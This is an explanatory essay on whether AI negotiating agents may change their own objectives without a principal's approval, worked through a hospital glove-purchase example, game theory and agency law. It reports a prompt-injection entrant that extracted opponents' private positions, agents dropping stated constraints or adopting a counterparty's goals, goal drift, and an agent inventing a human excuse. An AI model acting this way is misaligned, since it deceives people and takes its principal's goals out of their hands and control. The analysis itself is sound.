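# Should AI agents renegotiate their own objectives without human ratification?

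## AI agents that bargain on people's behalf

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal for someone and has some freedom to choose how. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and can read requests, write replies and operate other software. A negotiating agent bargains for a person or organisation, called its principal. It asks for quotes, makes and answers offers and, if the principal allows it, closes the deal. The other party, called the counterparty, may be a human or another agent with its own principal.

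Mostly these agents settle terms: a price, a quantity, a delivery date. Two agents that can converse freely can also settle what they are trying to achieve, though. A buying agent with orders to find the lowest price might accept a proposal that both sides look for the arrangement with the lowest total cost, and from then on judge every offer by that standard. Its principal might be delighted, or might never find out. The dispute is over whether an agent may make such a switch without ratification, meaning a human's approval of the pending deal. (In law the word has an older and narrower sense, a principal's later acceptance of something done without authority.)

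### Where an agent's objective comes from

Suppose a hospital is running low on disposable gloves. Its agent must buy 100,000 pairs at the lowest price it can get, paying at most 9 cents a pair, with delivery within 10 days. The supplier's agent must maximise its firm's margin. Each agent has an objective, a goal it uses to rank outcomes. The hospital's objective also includes limits that its agent must respect, however good an offer is otherwise.

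The hospital's agent gets most of this as text. Whoever sets it up writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before anything else, and a purchasing officer then types in each order. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which Claude models traded employees' belongings, shows how little text this takes. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes, and the answers shaped a system prompt for that person's agent. An employee named Mikaela added that her agent could buy one thing for under $5 as a gift to itself, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls.

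Tool permissions, by contrast, determine which actions the software around the model will carry out. The hospital might let its agent search catalogues and place orders up to $10,000, but not add new suppliers. No argument from the supplier's agent can change these limits, because ordinary code outside the model enforces them.

When an agent's instructions don't cover a situation, its behavior depends on how the developer trained it. Training inclines the model to follow orders, be polite and refuse certain requests, but it also leaves some habits that nobody intended. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a day out with an employee's dog explained its slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the model had slipped into imitating a human chatting online.

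Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text, and these usually stay the same while it negotiates the glove order. The model produces each word of its reply from the weights and its context, the text currently in front of it. The instruction "lowest price, at most 9 cents" is part of that context. If a different aim is put there, the same weights can serve it without retraining. An older bidding program, with its scoring rule written into the code, would need a programmer to make the change. The new aim lasts as long as its text stays in the context or in notes the agent saves and rereads.

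A second experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), comes close to demonstrating this. Employees in six offices sent agents to trade books for them, and the researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) reports that half of the agents were told to be ruthless and half were told to also make sure everybody got a book they liked. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026) reports that some of the more cooperative agents knowingly took books lower on their own person's list so that nobody would go home without one. A different instruction was enough to make some agents give up part of their principal's gain for other people. Instructions about bargaining style seem to matter less. In Project Deal, Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether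 items sold or on what buyers paid.

In Project Swap, the experimenters wrote the instruction. But a counterparty's messages enter the same context, and the agent has to read them to negotiate. Developers can train a model to give these messages less weight than its principal's words, which helps but sometimes fails. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes a competition of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, run by Jared Curhan, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues. One strong entrant, Inject+Voss, got opposing agents to reveal their private positions through prompt injection, planting instructions for the other model in the text it reads. If a hostile message can make an agent reveal a secret, a friendly and reasonable proposal to adopt a shared goal can surely get the agent to consider it.

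Permissions give less protection here than one might expect. An order for 100,000 pairs at 8 cents, arriving on day nine, passes any check on price, quantity and date, even if the agent agreed halfway through the negotiation to share the gains evenly with the supplier instead of getting the best price it could.

### The mechanics of bargaining

Computer scientists built programs that bargained long before language models existed. In the contract net, which Reid G. Smith introduced in 1980, a manager program announces a task, and contractor programs send proposals or decline. The manager picks the proposal that best meets its criteria, and the winner reports back when it has done the work. This process would fit the hospital's first step of asking several suppliers for a quote.

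*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes alternating offers as the standard format for negotiations between two parties. The agents take turns, and on each turn an agent can only make a proposal, accept the previous one, or end the talks without a deal (*Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network*, 2020).

Each side has a reservation value, the worst deal it would still prefer to no deal. For the hospital's agent, this is initially 9 cents per pair of gloves. If the supplier loses money below 7 cents, any price between the two leaves both sides better off than no deal. Negotiators call this range the zone of possible agreement. On 100,000 pairs, it is worth $2,000. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gives the example of a seller who will take no less than $225,000 and a buyer who will pay no more than $235,000, which makes the zone $10,000 wide.

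A party's outside option is what it gets if the talks fail, and a sensible reservation value depends on it. If a rival firm has already quoted the hospital 8 cents for the same gloves by the same date, paying 8.5 cents makes no sense, even if the agent's instructions allow it. The band shrinks to between 7 and 8 cents, and the sum at stake to $1,000. The 9-cent ceiling is still the limit the hospital set for its agent, but the outside option is a fact about the market, and the agent may well know more about it than the purchasing officer does.

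Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) put these ideas in a form that also covers deals with several issues in *PieArena*, a test of how well language models negotiate. A deal ω is a list of terms. Party *i* values it at *u*ᵢ(ω) and would get *b*ᵢ by walking away, so its surplus is *u*ᵢ(ω) − *b*ᵢ. Both sides prefer a deal to no deal when each has a positive surplus. A deal breaker has a value of minus infinity. For the hospital, delivery on day 12 is a deal breaker because no discount makes up for it.

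Within the ten days, however, the two sides may be able to increase the total they are dividing. Suppose the supplier has a lorry passing the hospital on day nine, any earlier delivery would cost it an extra $300, and the hospital doesn't need the gloves before day ten. Choosing day nine over day four then adds $300 to the total, and the agents can bargain over that $300 too.

Some models were already good at finding such gains in 2025. In one exercise, Zhu and colleagues had 23 pairs of business students negotiate a job offer with several issues to settle, at the end of a negotiation course. On average the students captured 87% of the largest total surplus available. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 negotiating with each other captured 96%. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 captured only 80%, but this rose to 90% when the researchers added software to help the model plan and track the other side's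 preferences. Before ranking any model, the researchers also checked that it would walk away when no mutually acceptable deal existed, an important skill for an agent that can spend someone's money.

The value function *u* stays fixed throughout. The parties search among the terms, and *u* measures how well each has done. PieArena scores an agent by a payoff rule that the experimenters fixed beforehand, so an agent that adopted a new objective during the talks would still be scored on the old one. Alternating offers leaves even less room for change, because none of its three moves lets an agent propose a new objective. The agents in Project Deal, by contrast, haggled in plain English without a set protocol, and the format would not have stopped one of them from suggesting a shared objective.

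*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) offers a borderline case. Two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One yields on some of its user's preferences, and the other pays it in a virtual currency, which it can then spend on another errand that matters more to its user. Although nobody's objective appears to have changed, the assistant that yielded has decided on its user's behalf that the other errand outranks, say, being close to the beach. If it is wrong, it is working from a ranking its user never held.

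### Project Deal

In Project Deal, AI agents closed deals without anyone checking them first. In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 employees, gave each a budget of $100, and promised that they would exchange the actual goods their agents bought and sold. Interviews covered what people wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. One person asked for an agent that acted like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent played that role. The agents then met in Slack channels. The system looped through the agents at random, and on its turn each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal.

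Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. One run was real, meaning people would exchange goods based on its deals, and the other three were for comparison. Participants did not learn which run was real until they had answered a survey. In two of the four runs, each participant had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model, and those who got it did worse without seeming to notice. In the real run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants rated the deals as fair overall, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

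Once trading began, no human took part. The agents did not ask the people they represented for approval or consult them during a bidding war. Anthropic adds in a footnote that it does not think anyone should deploy agents this way in the real world.

The conditions were easy. The median price across the four runs was $12, participants traded with colleagues, and Anthropic had not tried to make the market especially adversarial. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that agents can close small deals unsupervised and that people will mostly accept the results. It is much weaker evidence about deals that change an agent's objectives, which Anthropic did not set out to study.

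### Commercial use, and when to ask

Firms already let agents bargain for larger stakes. PYMNTS reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to negotiate binding contracts with suppliers, in deals too numerous for any human team to handle. It also reports that the rules governing how agents negotiate are still catching up. For consumers, CarEdge offers automated negotiation with car dealers, and Kern (2026) interviews the company's head in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*. Artificial Lawyer's *Anthropic’s Project Deal* (2026) points to a further opportunity in complex deals between businesses, of the kind that involve lawyers.

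One response to this volume is to give up on human approval during the negotiations. Tomašev and colleagues argue that because AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, real-time human oversight "will often be impossible" and safeguards have to be in place beforehand. That is plausible for agents that trade computing time by the second, but much less so for an order of gloves, where a purchasing officer could read a short summary, approve it within the hour and still get the delivery on time.

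At least one developer, Anthropic, appears undecided about how its agents should negotiate for users. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company was asking law firms for advice on the question, covering anything from shop prices to salaries. By Colliander's account of the report, Anthropic was weighing how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". It had also explored having the user sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. 凤凰网 relays the same points and adds that Anthropic was studying norms for how models should bargain with one another. The *Financial Times* relied on unnamed people and Anthropic declined to comment, so the story is evidence only of what the company is considering.

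An agent also has to know which developments to check in about, as well as how often. No purchasing officer wants a message about every half-cent change in price. If the supplier's agent offers 8 cents a pair for delivery on day nine, the hospital has already stated its preferences on both price and date. But the supplier's agent might instead offer 8 cents on condition that the two agents plan the hospital's glove orders together from now on, to keep costs down for both the hospital and the supplier. The hospital has said nothing about such an arrangement, and its agent could write the new aim into its own notes and continue without asking. This raises the question of which agreements between agents may change what an agent pursues, and who must approve them.

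## What it means for an agreement to change an objective

The hospital's agent may receive a new price, date or proposal every few seconds while negotiating the glove order, and it can accept most of them without changing its objective. Identifying the exceptions requires a definition of an objective and a test for when one has changed.

An objective consists of ends, weights and constraints. Ends are the outcomes the agent pursues, such as a low price. Weights determine how much of one end it will give up for another, such as how many cents it would pay to get the gloves a day sooner. Constraints are limits it may not trade away. The hospital's agent has a single end, a low price, so it needs no weights. Its constraints are the quantity, the price ceiling and the delivery date. If the supplier's profit became a second end, the agent would need a weight to compare the supplier's dollars with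 the hospital's.

A deal changes an agent's objective if the agent would afterwards rank some outcomes differently, even with the same information and when it is not carrying out the deal.

The condition about information is there because agents often have good reason to change their minds. Suppose the hospital's agent prefers one supplier, learns that its factory has flooded, and switches to another. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2012) explains how standard rational choice theory handles such cases, before criticising the theory. In this theory, a person has fundamental preferences over fully specified outcomes and derived preferences over actions. Only the derived preferences change, when the person learns something new about where an action is likely to lead. Learning about the flood changes which supplier the hospital's agent prefers, but the agent still wants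 cheap gloves within ten days.

The exception for performance is needed because every contract restricts what an agent can do. Once the agent has agreed to pay 8.5 cents, it must do so even if a rival offers 8 cents the next morning. If keeping a promise counted as having a new objective, every deal would change the agent's objective. The exception fits the model in Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, where a contract rules out some courses of action and a party that honours it picks the best of the rest, using the same utility function as before.

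This exception could become a loophole. Two agents might agree that from now on each will want what the other wants, and then describe everything they do afterwards as performance. So performance has to mean carrying out duties that still leave an agent some choices to make by its old objective, such as a duty to pay 8.5 cents. An agent that accepts a duty to judge every future choice by a new standard has replaced its objective, whatever the agents call it in their contract.

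Comparing a human negotiator's rankings before and after a deal is mostly a thought experiment, but someone could run the comparison on a language model. They would save a copy of the agent's context from before the talks, add any facts the agent has learned since, and give the old and new versions the same choice, one that the deal doesn't cover.

### Five deals

| Deal | What the agents agree |
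|---|---|
| Price deal | The hospital pays 8.5 cents a pair and the gloves arrive in 8 days |
| Shipment deal | The gloves come in two deliveries, both within 10 days |
| Delay deal | The price falls to 7 cents, but delivery takes 20 days |
| Joint-surplus deal | Both agents now maximise the combined gain of the hospital and the supplier |
| Price-floor deal | Two suppliers' agents agree never to quote below 9 cents |

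The price deal does not change the hospital's objective. It may still be a poor deal, wasting $500 if the agent passed over a rival's quote of 8 cents, but the hospital can see this because it and its agent still judge deals by the same standard.

The shipment deal doesn't appear to change the objective either, because the order specified when the gloves must arrive but not how many lorries should bring them.

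The delay deal is harder to classify. It would cost the hospital $1,500 less than the price deal, but the order made ten days a limit, so no saving should justify exceeding it. If an agent signs anyway, one way to find out whether its objective has changed is to give it next month's order with the same limit. If it is again willing to accept a longer delivery time for a lower price, it now treats the limit as something to weigh against savings, and its objective has changed. If it holds the next supplier to ten days, it has disobeyed its instructions once and its objective is intact. The hospital runs out of gloves in both cases, so the distinction matters more for predicting what the agent will do next than for deciding whether it should have signed.

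The joint-surplus deal clearly changes the objective, and by more than its friendly wording suggests. Take the supplier's break-even price of 7 cents and the hospital's ceiling of 9. At a price of *p* cents the hospital gains 9 − *p* on each pair and the supplier gains *p* − 7. The sum is 2 cents whatever *p* is. An agent with orders to find the lowest price has therefore become indifferent to price, and up to $2,000 could move from the hospital to the supplier without affecting its ranking at all. The two agents could add a rule for dividing the gain, which would repair this particular defect. They would still choose between suppliers, dates and quantities by the total. Suppose that next month a rival offers gloves at 7.5 cents while the present supplier charges 8. Switching would save the hospital $500 and cost the supplier $1,000 in lost margin. The agent would have switched under its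 old objective, but under the new one it stays. (This assumes that the rival, which is not a party to the deal, doesn't count in the sum.)

In the price-floor deal, the agents work for two competing suppliers, and each has orders to maximise its own firm's margin. They agree to the floor because it stops them from undercutting each other, and they still set prices above 9 cents to maximise their own firms' margins. If one of them broke the pact, the other would presumably go back to undercutting. So the deal doesn't change either agent's objective, unless an agent keeps refusing to quote below 9 cents after the pact has lapsed. The hospital, which had no part in the agreement, now pays the most it can. The test therefore can't be used to distinguish good deals from bad ones, and whether the law permits a price floor is a separate question.

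### Changed incentives and changed ends

An agreement can make an agent behave far more cooperatively without changing its objective. The prisoner's dilemma shows how. Suppose the hospital and the supplier each choose whether to give the other an honest forecast (cooperate) or a padded one (defect). If both cooperate, each gains $3. If only one defects, the defector gains $5 and the other gets nothing. If both defect, each gets $1. An agent whose only objective is to make money for its own principal will defect whatever it expects the other side to do, because $5 is more than $3 and $1 is more than nothing. Two such agents therefore get $1 each, when they could have had $3 each by cooperating.

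Now suppose they first sign an enforceable contract that requires a lone defector to pay the cooperator $3. Defecting against a cooperator now yields only $2, less than the $3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector yields $3 in compensation, more than the $1 from defecting too. Cooperating is now each side's best choice whatever the other does. Any payment above $2 would have the same effect, and if both sides respond sensibly, neither has to pay it.

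Economists have designed several contracts like this. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) recounts that Andreoni and Varian (1999) let players promise each other rewards for cooperating, and Qin (2008) made them owe money for defecting. Rewards can be expensive for one side. In one of Fligler's examples, a player who would get 7 from mutual cooperation has to settle for less than 6 to bring it about. Penalties avoid this because they don't change the payoffs from mutual cooperation. Fligler proposes that defectors destroy money instead of paying it to anyone, because with three or more players the payments can give some of them a reason to collude against the rest. All three schemes work on players who care only about their own payoff.

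The alternative is to make the agent care about the other side. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, represents this by adding the other player's payoff, multiplied by some weight, to the player's own. Call the weight *w*. If the counterparty cooperates, the agent scores 3 + 3*w* for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so it cooperates when *w* is above 2/3. If the counterparty defects, it scores 5*w* for cooperating and 1 + *w* for defecting, and it cooperates when *w* is above 1/4. Once *w* exceeds 2/3, therefore, it cooperates in both cases. (With a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 it behaves rather perversely, cooperating with defectors and defecting against cooperators.)

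| Agent A and agent B | Payoffs to A, B | Payoffs with the contract | A's score at *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5.1 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0, 5 | 3, 2 | 3.5 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 5, 0 | 2, 3 | 5.0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.7 |

When two agents with *w* = 0.7 meet, each principal gets $3, exactly as under the contract, so someone who saw only this game could not tell which arrangement was in force. Suppose that a week later, in an unrelated matter, the hospital's agent can give up $10 of the hospital's money so that the supplier gains $16. The agent would do it, because it weights the supplier's gain at 0.7, and −10 + 0.7 × 16 = 1.2, which is more than zero. The payment contract would never lead it to do this, because that contract covers only the forecasts. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and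 colleagues, 2026), in which language-model agents negotiate contracts with each other, gives an everyday example of the problem. People who share their banking credentials with an agent would not want it to donate freely to charity from their account, however good its intentions.

The agent that cares is also easier to exploit. If its counterparty defects, it keeps cooperating and scores the outcome as 3.5, even though its principal gets nothing. Under the contract, its principal would have received $3, provided someone could establish who defected and collect the money.

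Sharing profits can look even more like a change of objective. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, propose that agents commit in advance to hand over a proportion of whatever they earn in a game. In the forecast game, cooperation becomes the best choice whatever the other side does once each agent passes on a little more than 40% of its earnings. At 40%, an agent keeps 60 cents of each dollar it earns and receives 40 cents of each dollar the other earns. The other's dollar is then worth 40/60, or 2/3, as much to it as its own, which is the same threshold as before. Within the game, a profit-sharing agent therefore has the same incentives as an agent whose objective gives that weight to the other's earnings. But the profit-sharing agent still aims to make money for its own principal, and outside the game it won't spend $10 to give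 someone else $16. The test therefore has to cover more than how an agent carries out the deal.

Sometimes caring a bit about the other side isn't enough to make the best joint outcome stable. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) calculates, for many games, how much weight players must give to everyone's total payoff before it is. In Bertrand competition, where firms compete by undercutting one another's prices, no finite weight is enough. Suppose two suppliers charge the same price and split a profit of $100. Either can cut its price slightly and take nearly all of it. A supplier that counts its rival's profit at weight *w* compares 50 + 50*w* from splitting with almost 100 from undercutting. At the price that maximizes joint profit, it stops gaining from undercutting only when *w* reaches 1, meaning it values its rival's profit as much as its own. The price-floor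 deal prevents undercutting with a rule and leaves each agent as selfish as it was.

A deal that works through payments can also do harm. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes a game in which two players can each swerve or go straight. Their total payoff is highest when the first player swerves and the second goes straight, which gives them 1 and 2 respectively. If the first player commits to paying the second 20 when that happens, the first player is certain to go straight, because swerving could mean having to pay. The second player then has to swerve. The first player gets 2 and the second gets nothing, so the total falls from 3 to 2 even though neither player's objectives have changed.

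### Persuasion

Some of the early bargaining programs could also argue. *Persuasive Argumentation in Negotiation* (Sycara, 1990) presented PERSUADER, a program for labour disputes that modelled how arguments change negotiators' beliefs and behaviour. *Reaching agreements through argumentation* (Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik, 1998) worked out a formal logic for such arguments. In this logic, an agent at any time pursues a consistent subset of its desires as goals. It forms intentions from those goals, and holds some intentions only because they contribute to others. An argument can add or remove an intention, or change the listener's preferences.

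Kraus and colleagues describe six kinds of argument: threats, promises of future reward, appeals to past promises, counterexamples from the listener's own past conduct, appeals to what others do, and appeals to self-interest. In one of their examples, a union wants a wage increase, and management threatens to lay people off if the union insists. The union prefers jobs to higher wages, so it withdraws the demand. It has dropped a goal, though Kraus and colleagues note that it may still want the increase. Under the test, the union's objective is unchanged, because it ranked jobs above wages all along and has only learned that it can't have both.

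The other five arguments mostly work in the same way, by telling the listener something or reminding it of something. For example, an employee who wants the company to pay for Japanese lessons points out that the company will soon face stiff Japanese competition. If the company agrees, it has seen that the lessons serve the priorities it already had.

An agent's priorities change when it ranks outcomes differently without having learned anything new about them. Suppose the supplier's agent proposes 8 cents and writes that an even split is the only decent outcome. The hospital's agent already knows that 8 is halfway between 7 and 9, so it has learned nothing about gloves, suppliers or hospitals. If it used to prefer 7.5 cents to 8 and now prefers 8, it has adopted equal division as a second goal. Kraus and colleagues thought it senseless to talk about fairness to a self-motivated agent, though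 they allowed that such appeals might influence cooperative agents that share a designer. Language models are trained to be polite, so they may be more open to these appeals, even from a stranger's agent.

A shift in attention is an intermediate case. Dietrich and List propose that people's preferences depend on which properties of the options are salient to them at the time. In their example, someone choosing a cake with both taste and health in mind ranks a sweet healthy cake first, then a healthy cake that isn't sweet, then a sweet unhealthy one. If health slips out of mind, the two sweet cakes tie for first place. The person has learned nothing new, and still gives health and sweetness the same relative importance whenever both come to mind. A supplier's agent that wrote page after page about reliability might similarly cause the hospital's agent to lose sight of price. The rankings differ,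 so the test counts this as a change while it lasts, but it should be easy to reverse. If showing the agent the original order again restores the old ranking, the agent had lost sight of its objective rather than been talked into a new one.

Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* mentions a traditional view, which they reject, that our fundamental preferences never change and only our information does. The view has some force for an AI agent, because one could say that the agent's only fundamental aim is to do what its principal wants, and that everything else, including "lowest price", is information about what that is. But a counterparty can supply such information too. The supplier's agent might remark that hospitals generally care more about steady supply than about price. If the hospital's agent believes this, it will behave just as if someone had altered its weights, and it will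 be able to say truthfully that it was responding to a fact. The agent should therefore treat claims about what the principal wants differently from claims about floods and lorries, since the hospital is the authority on what it wants and the agent can ask.

### Help that goes beyond the instructions

An agent may also depart from its instructions because it is trying to be useful, even if no one argues for the change. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that a client often cannot specify a task completely, because carrying it out takes local, up-to-date knowledge that the client doesn't have. The client therefore asks for a result and leaves the agent to find a way, which they call open delegation. An agent with planning autonomy may choose its own plan, while one with goal autonomy may also have or find goals.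 The price and shipment deals require only planning autonomy, but an agent that signs the joint-surplus deal exercises goal autonomy.

Falcone and Castelfranchi also distinguish levels of help. In literal help, the agent buys the gloves as ordered. In overhelp, it does more than the hospital asked without disturbing the hospital's plan, perhaps by getting the supplier to label the boxes by ward at no charge. In critical help, it achieves the result the hospital wanted by a different route, such as splitting the order between two suppliers. None of these changes the objective, as long as the limits hold.

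In hyper-critical help, the agent serves an interest that the client overlooked and does not fully deliver what the client asked for. Suppose the hospital's agent finds from the stock records that a second storeroom holds three weeks' supply of gloves. The delay deal now looks excellent, because it saves $1,500 and apparently nobody runs short. The ten-day limit may have been only a way to avoid running out, in which case the storeroom is simply a new fact. But the purchasing officer might know that those gloves are past their expiry date or that another department has reserved them. Falcone and Castelfranchi list such cases among the causes of conflict between client and agent. An agent that changes its part of a plan without reconsidering the rest can ruin the whole plan, and it may also lack the authority to make the change.

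The order made the delivery date a constraint. An agent that drops this constraint on its own initiative has changed what it was told to pursue, even if its reasoning about the storeroom is sound. It could have helped just as much by reporting what it found and letting the purchasing officer relax the constraint.

### Subgoals that take over

Agents constantly adopt subgoals, and most are harmless. To get low prices over many orders, the hospital's agent might decide to stay on good terms with its supplier, and the two agents might agree to treat each other as preferred partners. This looks a lot like the joint-surplus deal, but the difference shows when good relations and low prices conflict. If a rival offers 7.5 cents, the current supplier wants 8, and nothing else favours staying, an agent that values the relationship as a means will leave. An agent that stays has come to value the relationship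 as an end.

Under Falcone and Castelfranchi's definition, an agent that adopts a client's goal has it "since and for so long as" the client does. The same standard should apply to subgoals, so that an agent keeps a subgoal only as long as it serves the goal above it. In the logic of Kraus and colleagues, an intention can include a record of the further intention it contributes to, so an agent built on that logic could check whether a subgoal still serves the goal above it.

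A language-model agent may have no such record. Suppose it writes "keep this supplier happy" in its notes without adding that the purpose is to get low prices. When it rereads the note a month later, it could easily take it for a standing instruction. The objective changes when the agent first puts the supplier's happiness ahead of the price for its own sake, not when it makes the agreement. Without an agreement, this would be goal drift, a gradual departure from an assigned objective that nobody agreed to, which researchers have studied in separate experiments. Keeping the reason next to the subgoal ("keep this supplier happy, because it gives us better prices") would be a simple precaution, though it only works if the agent checks whether the reason still holds.

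### Instructions too vague to settle the matter

All of this assumes that the agent started with a definite ranking, which it often won't have. If the purchasing officer had typed "get us a good deal on gloves, fairly soon", no one could say whether 7 cents in 20 days beats 8.5 cents in 8 days. Even the actual order leaves gaps. It didn't mention the number of deliveries, so the shipment deal seemed unproblematic, but a second delivery may mean paying someone to staff the loading bay twice.

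Strohmaier and Messerli point out that if a person's preferences can be incomplete, preference change includes adding a ranking where there was none. In their example, someone browsing films on a streaming service changes their preferences by settling on a ranking of the films. This definition is reasonable for people but would be unworkable as a rule for agents, because an agent with vague instructions would change its objective with almost every decision and would have to seek approval for each one or do nothing.

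It seems better to say that the test gives no verdict where there was no earlier ranking to compare. The agent is filling a gap, which is a large part of what its principal wants it for, but it matters whose interests guide the guess. If the agent accepts two deliveries because it expects the hospital wouldn't mind, it is doing its job, perhaps badly. If it accepts because the supplier's agent suggested that convenience for both firms should decide whatever the order leaves open, the supplier has helped write the hospital's objective. An agent with either reason may sign the same contract, but the two should behave differently after the purchasing officer complains about the loading bay. An agent that was guessing at the hospital's wishes will insist on a single delivery next time, while one that has adopted the supplier's suggestion will keep weighing the complaint against the supplier's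 convenience.

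## Authority and ratification in agency law

People who bargain for others have always had to fill gaps in their instructions, and some exceed their authority. Most American law on the subject comes from court decisions, which the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) condenses into rules. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, so its rules aren't statutes, but courts often follow them.

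Under these rules, agency arises when one person (the principal) shows that they want another (the agent) to act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent agrees. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning the agent owes the principal loyalty in everything connected with the job. Suppose for now that the hospital employs a human buyer with the same orders as its AI agent.

### What the buyer may sign

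The buyer has actual authority to sign a deal if they reasonably believe, because of what the hospital has said or done, that it wants them to sign. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a teaching text, gives an example of how each requirement can fail. An assistant who is given $5 for a cup of coffee and buys a $12,000 espresso machine on the boss's account probably lacks authority, because it isn't reasonable to believe the boss wanted the machine. An assistant who buys the boss a $5 coffee after reading in a trade magazine that bosses like this probably lacks authority too, because the belief came from the magazine and not from anything the boss said or did. For the same reason, a supplier's remark that hospitals generally care more about steady supply than about price doesn't give the buyer authority.

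An agent also has authority for acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask how to send it. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when the post would have cost $75, and probably has authority to do so. The shipment deal is similar, since using two lorries is a way to get the gloves there within ten days.

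The delay deal is outside the buyer's authority, because the hospital stated the limit. The hospital has done nothing to suggest that the limit no longer matters, even if the buyer thinks so after finding three weeks' supply in a second storeroom. The Restatement imposes a separate duty to act only within actual authority and to follow lawful instructions. A buyer who signs the deal breaches that duty, even if the deal turns out well.

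The joint-surplus deal has a more basic problem. The rule on incidental acts covers acts that serve the principal's existing objectives, so it can hardly authorise the buyer to replace them. A subgoal of staying on good terms with the supplier would be enough to secure any long-run savings on gloves that pooling gains might bring.

In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises*, a 2009 decision that Open Casebook reprints, the Nebraska Supreme Court drew a similar line. Frank Koricic had signed medical papers for his mother for years, always with her permission. When she entered a nursing home, he signed the admission papers, including an agreement to arbitrate disputes instead of going to court. The form stated that admission didn't depend on signing the agreement. The court held that his authority covered the papers the home required, but not an optional agreement that gave up his mother's right to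 a jury trial. The joint-surplus deal is also optional if the supplier would sell gloves without it.

A patient can easily supply the missing authority. In 2014, a federal court in Pennsylvania upheld a similar agreement because a blind patient had told a nurse that his wife should sign for him and had stayed in the room while she read and signed the papers.

However, a general instruction to use one's judgment would probably not be enough to authorise the joint-surplus deal. A buyer who maximises the combined gain is working partly for the supplier, and the Restatement forbids an agent to deal with the principal on behalf of an adverse party. The principal can consent to such conduct, but only if the agent acts in good faith and discloses the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also cover a specific transaction, or a specified type of transaction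 that one could expect in the ordinary course of the job. Permission to share savings on delivery costs equally with glove suppliers would probably qualify, but permission to pursue whatever aims the agent and the other side think best would not.

The two negotiators also can't make the change permanent. A principal can nearly always revoke an agent's authority by notifying the agent, whatever the principal and agent agreed earlier. The supplier might still sue the hospital for breach of contract, but the buyer would have to go back to looking for the lowest price.

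### What the supplier may assume

If the buyer signs the delay deal anyway, the hospital may still have to honour it because of apparent authority. An agent's deal binds the principal if the counterparty reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent has authority to make it. If the hospital has written to suppliers that this buyer handles all its glove orders, a supplier that has never heard of the ten-day limit can reasonably believe that the buyer has authority to agree to delivery in 20 days. The hospital must then accept the gloves on day 20 and raise the matter with its buyer.

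Somebody has to bear the loss, even if putting it on the hospital looks harsh. Rasmusen (2004) points out that the agent usually can't bear it, because the agent may be too poor to pay or may have fled. Desai and Riedl add that if principals could disown their agents' bad deals and keep the good ones, nobody could rely on an agent.

The buyer's own assurances can't create apparent authority. In Koricic, the nursing home argued that the mother had let her son go to the office to sign papers. The court found that nothing she did suggested he could sign away a jury trial, and that nobody would expect such an agreement among admission papers. The supplier has the same problem with the joint-surplus deal. A letter naming someone as the glove buyer gives no reason to think the hospital wants that person to look after the supplier's profits. If the supplier proposed the deal, it has good reason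 to question the buyer's authority to accept.

### Accepting the deal afterwards

If the buyer had neither kind of authority, the hospital can still adopt the deal by ratifying it. Ratification gives an unauthorised act the effect it would have had if the agent had possessed actual authority from the start, and it takes only the principal's decision. In *Ratification*, Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement as its Reporter, explains the limits on this power as a compromise between ensuring that the principal really consented and being fair to the counterparty.

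A principal can ratify an act only if the agent acted, or claimed to act, for the principal. The American Law Institute reports a case in which a company sent unlawful text messages advertising loans. The court held that the lenders could not have ratified the messages because the sender was not their agent and did not claim to be. Both glove deals meet this requirement because the buyer signed in the hospital's name. The joint-surplus deal meets it even though the buyer will afterwards work partly for the supplier, so the requirement screens out little.

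The hospital must also accept the whole deal or none of it. CACI, California's standard civil jury instructions, cites the rule that a principal can't split a transaction and keep only the benefits. The hospital therefore can't take the 7-cent price from the delay deal and insist on delivery in ten days, though it can propose that as a new deal. If the buyer won the price by falsely claiming to have a lower quote, ratifying the deal also makes the hospital responsible for the lie.

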